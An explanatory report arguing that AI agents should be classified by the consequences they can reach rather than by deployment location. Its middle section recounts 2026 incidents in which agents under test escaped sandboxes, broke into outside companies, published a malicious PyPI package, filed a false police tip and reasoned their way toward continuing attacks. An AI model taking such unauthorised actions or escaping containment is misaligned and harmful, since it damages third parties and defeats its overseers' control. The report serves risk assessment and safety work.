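# Classifying AI Agents by the Real-World Consequences They Can Reach

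## What it means to classify an agent by what it can reach

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that act on other systems, for example to query a database, make a payment or control a web browser. Companies that run agents and governments that regulate them sort agents into risk classes to decide how much testing, supervision and restriction each needs. One way is to classify an agent by where it is used. An agent in a test environment counts as low risk, an agent that only employees use counts as somewhat riskier, and an agent on the public market is subject to the full set of duties. The alternative is to classify an agent by the consequences it can reach. An assessor works out what the agent could do to the world with its tools, passwords and connected systems, and sets the class by that.

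The two methods often give the same result. They give different results for agents that no outsider uses but that have access to systems that outsiders depend on.

### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools. When the model's output includes a tool request, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this surrounding program scaffolding. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, with a system having more of it the more it acts directly in the world, over long horizons and with little human direction. On this account, an image classifier has very little agency, and a language model without scaffolding is not yet an agent. The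 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says there is no single agreed definition of an agent. It adds that most definitions include planning and acting over multiple steps.

Tools differ in what they let an agent do. A search tool only reads from a database, while a tool that updates customer records writes to one. IMDA singles out "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing at the same machine, and developers don't have to define the functions beforehand.

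Most systems worth protecting check who is making a request. The agent presents a credential, a password, key or token that lets its holder act on the system. The system then applies the agent's permissions, which are the actions it directly allows that agent to take. A bank could issue one credential for viewing balances and another for moving money. In practice, agents often work with the access of whoever created them. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners' worries about agents, quotes a healthcare governance professional who describes how an employee with clearance for patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who has no clearance, and who can then get the records by asking the agent.

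A sandbox is a computing environment that its builders intend to isolate from other systems, so that an agent can run code or delete files inside it without affecting anything outside. The isolation sometimes fails. In July 2026, agents being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and spent days in the AI company Hugging Face's production systems, the live systems that customers use, according to KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026).

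### What location stands for

An agent's deployment location is where it runs and for whom. It may run in an isolated test, in internal use, or on release to outside users. Internal deployment means that only the organisation that developed the agent uses it. Chan and colleagues count this as deployment too, and they suggest that outsiders may especially need information about it when banks or cloud providers build agents for themselves.

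Regulators and safety teams care about where an agent is deployed because it stands in for things that are harder to measure. A public agent is exposed to more people than an internal one, so any fault in it recurs more often. Some of those people are hostile and will type or plant text that diverts the agent from its task, which is called prompt injection. Each step from testing to internal use to public release also supposedly brings the agent closer to important systems.

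All of these links are weak. The number of people who use an agent is a poor guide to the number it affects, because an agent whose only user is a database administrator can alter the records of a million customers. An internal agent can encounter hostile text whenever it opens an email from outside or browses the web. It can also be closer to real systems than an external agent is. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how outside users of the most advanced AI get metered and logged access with limited permissions, while the developer's own staff can rewrite the system's instructions, change which tools it connects to, and set AI systems to invoke one another with minimal oversight.

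*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers often let internal models run with high autonomy, open sensitive systems and act directly on the company's infrastructure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites earlier research by Stix and others suggesting that an internal model may need permission to read, write and execute on its own weights, its training, or the mechanisms that oversee it. Classifying agents by location would rank such a model below a shopping assistant because it has no customers.

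### Three questions about consequences

An assessor who classifies an agent by the consequences it can reach examines those consequences directly instead of relying on a proxy. The assessor determines what the agent can affect, how bad the effects could be, and which tier the agent therefore belongs in.

An agent's reachable set is all the systems and people it could affect, directly or through what it can already affect. Much of this reach is indirect. An agent that can edit one installation script can affect every machine that later runs the script, even though nobody gave it access to those machines. Security researchers draw this as a graph, with lines from each account to whatever it may use. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, describes methods that define an action's scope of impact as every resource that whoever takes the action can reach by following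 those lines.

How bad the effects could be depends on what the agent can reach and on whether anyone can undo the harm afterwards. An agent may do trivial harm in each of many systems or ruin the only one it touches. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring method for agents that companies build for themselves, therefore scores the systems an agent can access separately from the scale of the harm it could do.

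A tier is a risk class to which fixed duties or safeguards attach. A safeguard is anything that blocks, limits or reverses an action. IMDA reports that the automation company Dayos applied this approach to an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos lets the agent reset passwords without an engineer, requires an engineer's approval before it repairs a broken connection between systems, and bars it from production deployments.

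Classifying agents by what they can reach can give very different results from classifying them by location. Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot with no tools, and ten million people use it. The chatbot is external, but it can only give people text to read. Wrong advice about a drug dose could still hurt someone, and the number of readers counts in the rating, but any further effect depends on a reader deciding to act. Now suppose the same company runs an agent for forty of its engineers and gives it credentials for the production database. Classification by location puts this agent in a lower class than the chatbot because it is internal. Yet it can affect every customer the company has, and a mistake can damage their data without anyone first deciding to act on the agent's output.

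Something close to the second case has happened. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The agent also deleted the backups, because the same credential gave access to both. This is the practitioner's own account and doesn't show how common such losses are, but it does show that the agent needed no further access to make the deletion permanent.

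Such an agent could use the same model as a harmless chatbot. *The risk of an AI system*, a contribution to the European Commission's Futurium discussion platform, argues that two systems with exactly the same model can carry radically different risk, depending on their data and tools. Reach is a property of the agent as it is set up, including its credentials and network, and it changes when they change.

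### Where "blast radius" comes from

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm an agent could do within its reachable set if it fails. The term comes from explosives, where it means how far from the charge an explosion does damage. It was in use in cloud security by 2015, when Rich (2015) published *Cloud Security Best Practice*, a post for the security firm Securosis. Rich recalls first hearing the term from Shannon Lietz of DevSecOps.org, and recommends that companies spread their projects over many separate accounts with a cloud provider. An administrator of one account has no power over the others, so an intruder who takes over one project finds it very hard to move to another.

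The practice behind the phrase is older. Amazon's cloud business launched its Availability Zones in 2008, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). These sites share no power supply or core network, so an interruption in one leaves the others running. Amazon's engineers later divided some services further into cells, each a complete copy that serves its own group of customers. In an example from AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?*, a service has ten cells with 10% of the customers in each, so a fault that stays inside one cell doesn't affect the other 90%.

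Reliability engineers also use the term in chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system to learn whether the rest keeps working. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* lists "Minimize Blast Radius" among its rules because an experiment on live traffic can harm customers. The rule is hard to follow, and in O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Minimize Blast Radius*, practitioners report that experiments designed for a small percentage of users caused cascading failures, affected more people than intended and had to be stopped in an emergency.

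Reliability engineers typically start from a part that breaks and trace the damage outward. Slides from a reliability engineering conference, published by USENIX (2024), reduce this reasoning to one step, from failure modes to worst-case impacts. The blog post *Agent Blast Radius*, on tianpan.co, replaces the question of which other systems fail if a component fails with the question of what worst action an agent could take with its present tools and permissions. A misconfigured load balancer, which spreads traffic over servers, fails mechanically, and its connections determine what fails with it. An agent that meets an obstacle chooses another step, and may combine two ordinary tools in a way that nobody foresaw. Engineers can't list all of an agent's failure modes in advance, so they have to start from what its permissions allow.

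Following this logic, Jarmak defines a coding agent's blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before some system requires a new authorization decision. Credentials, network routes and other services that will act on the agent's behalf all extend it. A warning in the agent's instructions does not shrink it, because the same process still holds the same credential. The drawback of this approach is that very general tools make the blast radius very large. A shell, for example, is a text interface that can run almost any program on a computer, so the worst action an agent with a shell could take is limited mainly by what that computer can connect to.

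### Capability, intended use and autonomy

Besides location and reach, AI systems can be classified by capability, intended use or autonomy. Classification by capability ranks systems by what they can do, such as how complex a goal they can handle and how many kinds of task they can perform. These are two of the dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). Classification by intended use sorts systems by the job for which a provider offers them. The European Union's AI Act works largely this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) objects that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, which is often not true of agents. Classification by autonomy sorts agents by how freely they decide, and several policy proposals use it.

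Autonomy is the property people most easily mistake for reach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper's five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. A developer can choose any of these levels without changing the agent's abilities or tools. The paper gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run unwatched in the background all day, which makes it highly autonomous, but it can affect almost nothing. Another agent may have many tools but be less autonomous because it stops to ask its user before continuing.

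IMDA calls the range of things an agent can reach its action-space. It illustrates the two properties with four versions of a software engineering agent.

| | Narrow range of action | Wide range of action |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Sees lists of files, needs approval to open one, cannot write or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
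| High autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result unaided |

An agent that reads files on its own is more autonomous than one that changes files with approval, but it has a narrower range of action. Ranking the two by range of action is better for estimating consequences. The first agent can disclose what it reads but cannot damage a file, while the second can damage any file if its approver carelessly allows the change. IMDA accordingly lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make harm more severe, and autonomy among those that make it more likely.

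Human approval still matters to the outcome, but how much it limits the agent depends on where it is enforced. If the agent's instructions tell it to ask before deleting anything, it can still delete without asking, and a single misreading is enough for it to do so. If separate software holds the call until a person agrees, the agent cannot delete on its own. Even then, as Jarmak notes, a credential that grants too much access still does so once the person has approved the call.

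## What agents under test reached in 2026

Between January and July 2026, agents interfered with outsiders' systems while AI developers and a government institute were running them for tests or internal research. The agents broke into companies' systems, entered a government health portal and sent police a false tip about a homicide. None of them was serving customers at the time, so classification by location would have placed them all in its lower classes.

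Classifying an agent by reach starts with a list of what it is connected to. In some of these cases, the testers believed a connection was closed when it was open. In others, they had granted the access on purpose. An assessor with an accurate list could have foreseen the harm in both kinds of case, but not in the largest case, where the agents made a new path themselves.

### Connections nobody knew were open

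Anthropic measures the hacking ability of its Claude models partly with capture-the-flag exercises. An agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the environments for some of these exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration left an internet connection open, although the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and both companies believed this.

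In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

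In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to the agent, which used them to enter the company's database. The agent had neither targeted nor identified this company before uploading the package. An assessor who listed only the agent's direct connections would have included PyPI but missed the security company, because finding it would also have required asking who installs packages from PyPI.

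A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. In the remaining incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

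An accurate list of connections would have been enough to predict this kind of harm, though not to identify the victims. The testers had instructed the agents to attack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so adding "open internet" to the list would have made the danger to real systems plain. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The testers' list was wrong because nobody had checked it against the actual network. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation.

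Anthropic has changed its mind about the rest of the explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude kept describing the real internet as simulated in its written reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let the task continue, and that the models were reckless. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The two diagnoses lead to different estimates of how likely an agent is to misuse an open connection, but what it can reach through that connection is the same under both.

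### Access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, knew that its agents were online. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out the most they can do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been told explicitly what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

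AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. In the most serious, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reported that other agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI says none of the actions caused real-world harm.

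The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandbox. Given that and the disabled filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. The list of connections was accurate here and pointed to the danger, but it was nearly useless for deciding what to protect, because an agent on the open internet can contact almost anyone. Misconfigured prompts explain part of the behaviour, but in some runs the agents overstepped their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

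An agent can cause harm through a connection it was deliberately given, without any hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved homicides. The agent filled in the form, writing that it recalled someone near the scene who matched the description, though the site contained no description of a perpetrator.

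Anthropic's rules barred the agent from signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The rules did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. An assessor who had listed "any form on any public web page" among the agent's connections would have had reason to ask which forms could have serious consequences, and a police tip line is an obvious example.

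Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with several others. Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

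A breach of an Australian government portal is harder to classify. In June, OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the safeguards its public models usually have, on a task about medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, or had deleted anything.

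Research on medical spending normally uses public websites, so OpenAI probably meant the agent to have some web access. A list of the agent's connections would then have included the portal's public pages but not the files behind them, which the agent reached through a weakness in the portal. An assessor could have foreseen this only by assuming that any public site the agent can contact may have such a weakness. That assumption is natural for a hacking test, where the agent's job is to find weaknesses, but few people would think to make it for an agent that gathers spending figures.

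### A path the agents made for themselves

The largest incident began in the environment that seemed safest from its description. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model finds and exploits security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that it never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of the incident. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally.

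Starting on 8 July, agents got onto the public internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they worked their way into the company's production systems. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the agents had

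- run their own code on 41 production servers that process datasets,
- taken full control of at least one production machine,
- obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and
- downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts on four other online services. In separate runs on 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to internet traffic. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

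A list of connections drawn up on 7 July would have included the package service. A careful assessor would have noticed that the service connected to the outside to fetch packages from public registries, but would have recorded the link as being for packages only. No document or network test would have shown that agents could use the service to reach Hugging Face, because the flaw was unknown.

OpenAI had some warning that the service was a weak point. By 26 May, agents in other runs had already used it to get online, and an internal team had seen disallowed internet access. In late June, agents took over the service, and in early July their heavy use made it fail. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Correcting the list after each discovery was not enough, because agents that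 had found one way through the service went on to find another. To allow for this, an assessor would have had to treat the sandbox as a safeguard that might fail and ask what the agents could reach if it did.

### Who noticed, and how late

Most of the organisations running these agents learned what had happened weeks or months afterwards.

| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed first, and when |
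|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | Up to 28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

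Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice for a week. The dates in OpenAI's technical report are consistent with this. The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI first saw suspicious activity on 19 July, in its own systems. It connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, when it found that its agents had held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

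OpenAI had received earlier alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test run, advised that there was no need to stop it, and let it continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they took the package service offline, but incident response leaders did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

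Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes a large security effort that spring and admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The "test" label probably made matters worse, because runs labelled as tests seemed to need the least watching.

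AISI was much faster, although it had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. Its security team spotted unusual data transfers out of its research systems, and AISI ended the tests and disabled access to the models the same day.

Telling the people affected took even longer. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't write to Services Australia until 10 September, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the message almost 36 hours later. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the false homicide tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that Philadelphia police objected to the two-month delay.

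### What location gets right

Despite these failures, there is a good case for treating tests as less dangerous than public releases. Almost all the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to no detected incident. Isolation also reduces reach when it is in place. Anthropic checked recent evaluations of unreleased models inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of anything outside. Even in the Hugging Face case, the agents had to use a substantial amount of computation to get online, while agents with an open connection did not.

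Release also adds users, some of them hostile, so small faults occur more often. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. According to ASD's summary (ASD, 2026), the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The harm was tiny, but it is much more likely to occur in a product with hundreds of millions of users than in a test with 122 runs.

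But release usually brings safeguards too, and testers deliberately remove them when testing for dangerous abilities. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the filters and reviews that protect OpenAI's products. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. For hacking tests, the location label therefore combines two opposing factors, because the agent has fewer people around it but is less restrained than the version customers get.

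A test lowers risk by isolating the agent, which limits what it can reach. A label such as "internal evaluation" is good evidence of low risk if somebody has confirmed that the agent is isolated. Nobody had confirmed this in Anthropic's exercises, and the agents at AISI were never meant to be isolated.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate of harm

Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure counts only the cases that one company detected, in one set of tests, with one search method, so it does not measure the overall chance that an agent under test will harm an outsider.

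The search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the January break-in. That brings the known runs to seven, but the seventh came from outside the original 141,006, so dividing seven by that total would also be wrong. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is reassuring about large break-ins. It is less reassuring about smaller harms, because Anthropic found the false police tip on 28 September, after publishing the result on 9 September.

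The total of 141,006 runs is also hard to interpret. It covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but Anthropic doesn't say how many had an open connection. An agent without a connection cannot break into an outside company, so any runs without one make the rate look lower. AISI gave its agents internet access and recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI also counted attempts that did no damage, and the models and tasks were different. But the gap is so wide that neither rate can serve as a general estimate.

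Four of the six runs came from the same exercise and hit the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's, so the six runs were not independent. The count might have been two if Irregular had chosen another name, and far higher if Anthropic had run that exercise a thousand more times.

Finally, these were hacking exercises with the usual filters switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, although the agent that entered the Medicare portal had only been asked to research medical spending. Even a reliable rate of runs that go wrong would not measure how much damage each one does. For example, the Mythos 5 break-in counts as one run of the six, but its package ran on 15 systems.

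## Deciding what is assessed, which failures are assumed and which safeguards count

Before listing an agent's connections, an assessor has to decide what counts as one agent, what kind of failure to assume, whether a small chance of harm should lower the agent's tier, and which safeguards to count. Two careful assessors who answer these questions differently can put the same agent in different tiers.

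### The unit of assessment

The unit of assessment is whatever receives a class. It can be a model, one configured agent, or all the agents that share a credential.

A model is too coarse a unit for judging reach, because the same model can run both a harmless chatbot and a database agent. It is still the right unit for judging skills, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and the assessor will need to know those skills when choosing which failures to assume.

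A configured agent is a model together with its instructions, tools, credentials and network connections. Assessing each configured agent separately suits agents that work alone, but it can miss what agents can do together. Suppose an insurer runs a claims agent that reads medical records and writes notes to a shared folder, and a mail agent that reads the folder and sends emails. An assessor who takes them one at a time will find that neither can leak a record, because the claims agent cannot send anything outside the company and the mail agent cannot open medical records. Together they can, because the mail agent can send whatever the claims agent writes in the folder. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats such cases as a separate kind of risk, in which nobody can trace the harm to a single agent.

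Splitting an agent into several with narrower permissions limits the damage one mistake can do. But splitting the insurer's agent keeps medical records inside the company only if something other than the two agents checks what passes through the folder.

Agents that share a credential are even harder to separate. If ten agents log in to a payment system with the same key, the system cannot tell them apart, and each can do everything the key allows. Treating all ten as one unit also shows how much they can do in total. If each agent's own software caps its refunds at $500 a day, the ten together can still pay out $5,000 a day.

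US regulators of chemical plants dealt with a similar problem in tanks. Under eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), a process is regulated when it holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. An owner who could count every tank as its own process might stay below every threshold, so the rule treats any group of interconnected vessels as a single process. Owners also cannot divide a process into sections to get a lower risk class for some of them, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Can a facility divide a process when assigning program levels?* The highest class that applies to any section applies to the whole process.

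Two vessels can count as one process even if no pipe connects them. EPA's *Applicability of program levels and prevention program requirements for co-located vessels* describes a tank of toluene diisocyanate, a toxic liquid, that stands close to equipment containing chlorine. The two are one process if a single event, such as a fire or a collision, could release both substances or interfere with efforts to contain the release. The same test is useful for an agent whose work another agent reviews. If the working agent can mislead or disable its reviewer, an assessor should classify the two agents together.

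The chemical rule stops at the edge of a company's control. EPA's *Applicability for a process at a facility connected to another facility* explains that a process at a separately run facility is not part of the larger company's site, even if a pipe joins them. This settles who has to file the safety plan, but a gas cloud can still cross the boundary. A company that assesses agents also needs to know which ones it is responsible for, and the unit it assesses needs some limit, or every agent that sends email would be grouped with every agent that reads it. A workable compromise is to assess agents together if they share a credential, a memory or a machine, or if they can give each other instructions. Their reachable set then includes everything else they can affect, including other companies' systems.

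### What kind of failure to assume

An agent's permissions show what it could do, but some of those actions would happen only by coincidence, and others only if an attacker intervened. A failure assumption states what the assessment assumes will go wrong. Chin divides AI risks by intent (accident or misuse) and by competence (systems that fail at something people want, or succeed at something people don't want). For agents, these distinctions give three useful assumptions: accidental error, manipulation by an outsider, and the agent's own harmful pursuit of a goal.

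In an honest error, the agent is trying to do its task and gets something wrong. It might pick the wrong customer, delete the wrong folder, or run the right command on the wrong machine. The assessor includes everything the agent could do by using its existing permissions in the wrong place or in the wrong amount. The assessor can usually leave out paths that take a long series of well-chosen steps, such as breaking into a stranger's server, because an agent seldom completes such a series by mistake.

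Manipulation makes those longer paths plausible, because an outsider chooses the steps. The outsider can also add resources to the agent's own, such as stolen passwords, knowledge of which records are valuable, and a server to receive them. Consider an agent that can read company files and open web pages but cannot change anything. It might show a file to the wrong colleague by mistake, but if manipulated, it can put the file's contents into the address of a web page it requests, which sends them to whoever runs that page.

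The consequences that manipulation adds depend on the attacker's access. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, distinguish an attacker who can tamper with the software a system is built from, one who can only send requests to the running service, and an insider with access to its data. They assume that an attacker with the right access can keep trying. On that assumption, an attacker can still manipulate an agent that resists a malicious instruction 99 times in 100.

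In harmful pursuit of a goal, the agent works competently towards something by means its operators would forbid, without any outsider's involvement. The assessor has to add whatever the agent could obtain by searching, including exposed passwords, unknown software flaws and the help of other agents, and can't rely on any safeguard the agent is able to switch off. How much this adds depends on the model's skill, which matters less for honest error. A weak model may never find the weakness in an insecure sandbox, but the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 found a flaw that nobody knew about. This kind of failure doesn't require malice either, since those agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

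The set of consequences an agent can reach usually grows as the assumed failure changes from honest error to manipulation to the pursuit of harmful goals, although an attacker may supply a password that no agent would find alone. Dam engineers can mostly avoid separating failures by cause, because released water flows the same way whether the release was accidental or deliberate. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998), from the US emergency management agency, cover any cause that breaches a dam and any unplanned release of water. What an agent does depends on why it failed, so a rating means little unless the assessor states the assumed failure next to it.

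Every assessment should assume at least that the agent can make honest errors. It is reasonable to also assume manipulation if the agent reads text from outsiders, and harmful pursuit if its model is skilled enough to gain new access. Applied strictly, though, these rules put many ordinary office agents in a high class because of events that may be very unlikely. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the class is used for.

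### Dams: the harm if it fails

Dam regulators classify a dam by the consequences of its failure, regardless of its present condition or how likely it is to fail. Under the FEMA guidelines, a dam has high hazard potential if its failure would probably kill at least one person. It has significant hazard potential if deaths are not probable but the failure could cause economic loss, damage the environment or disrupt vital services. It has low hazard potential if the losses would be small and fall mainly on the owner. A new, well-built dam above a town is therefore still high hazard.

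Engineers still judge likelihood, but of what happens after the failure. They use the worst "probable" scenario, which the guidelines define as realistic and reasonably expected. They need not imagine every circumstance that could put someone in the water's path, so they disregard an occasional hiker below the dam. They do consider floods, because a failure that may only fill the river channel on a dry day reaches houses during a flood. They count only the harm that the failure adds to what the flood would have done anyway. If the failure would bring down another dam downstream, the upper dam's class must be at least as high as the lower one's.

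These definitions replaced a confusing mix of earlier ones. Some agencies had labelled their classes A, B and C and others C, B and A, and their thresholds for high hazard ranged from zero to ten deaths. The agencies settled on a threshold of one or more probable deaths, which left much less room for dispute.

A dam's hazard class depends on what lies below it, so the class can change while the dam stays the same. *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time*, from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), calls this hazard creep. According to *Dams 2021*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020), the number of high-hazard dams in the United States more than doubled in 20 years, to about 15,600 in 2019, as development spread towards once rural dams. ASDSO's *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* puts the number at about 16,745 in 2025. ASCE (2026)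 quotes an expert describing schools and day cares appearing below dams designed for open country.

Inspecting only the dams would have missed this increase in danger, so the scheme does what it was designed to do, though the figures do not measure how many lives it has saved. Virginia DCR, the state's conservation department, warns that a reclassified dam usually fails the standards of its new class, and that the owner often has to rebuild parts of it because other people built houses. An agent's reach can also grow because of what others build. If one team connects a payment system to a database that another team's agent already edits, the agent's reach grows even though nobody has changed the agent.

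### Chemical plants: how far the gas travels

The chemical accident rule classifies processes partly by how far a release could travel. For a toxic gas, the plant's owner assumes that the largest quantity held in a single vessel or pipe all escapes within ten minutes, in nearly still air. The owner then calculates how far the gas would travel before it thinned to a set concentration. If that distance falls short of the nearest home, school or other public place, the process may qualify for Program 1, which carries the lightest duties. Other processes go into Program 3 if they belong to certain industries or fall under a federal workplace safety standard, and into Program 2 if they don't.

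The calculation ignores how unlikely the worst-case release is, and a good record cannot lower the class of a process whose gas would reach a school. But a process cannot enter Program 1 if a release has killed or injured anyone off the site in the previous five years. Owners in the higher programs must also analyse at least one release that is more likely than the worst case. Both provisions make the rule less dependent on an extreme event that may never happen.

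Assessors of agents have no equivalent of this calculation. Gas thins out as it spreads, so it is always harmless beyond some distance, but a malicious software package is equally dangerous at any distance. The number of steps between an agent and a victim is also a poor guide to how much harm the victim suffers. Assessors can still assume a complete release, for example that an agent discloses every record it can read, but they have to trace connections to find the limits of what the agent can reach.

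### Computer systems: the highest-rating rule

The scheme closest to agents is the one for the US government's own computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2004 as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 199. It separates three kinds of harm: loss of confidentiality, when information gets out; loss of integrity, when someone wrongly changes or destroys it; and loss of availability, when people cannot use it. An agency rates each kind of loss as low, moderate or high for every type of information on a system. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate means a serious one, and high means a severe or catastrophic one, which can include deaths.

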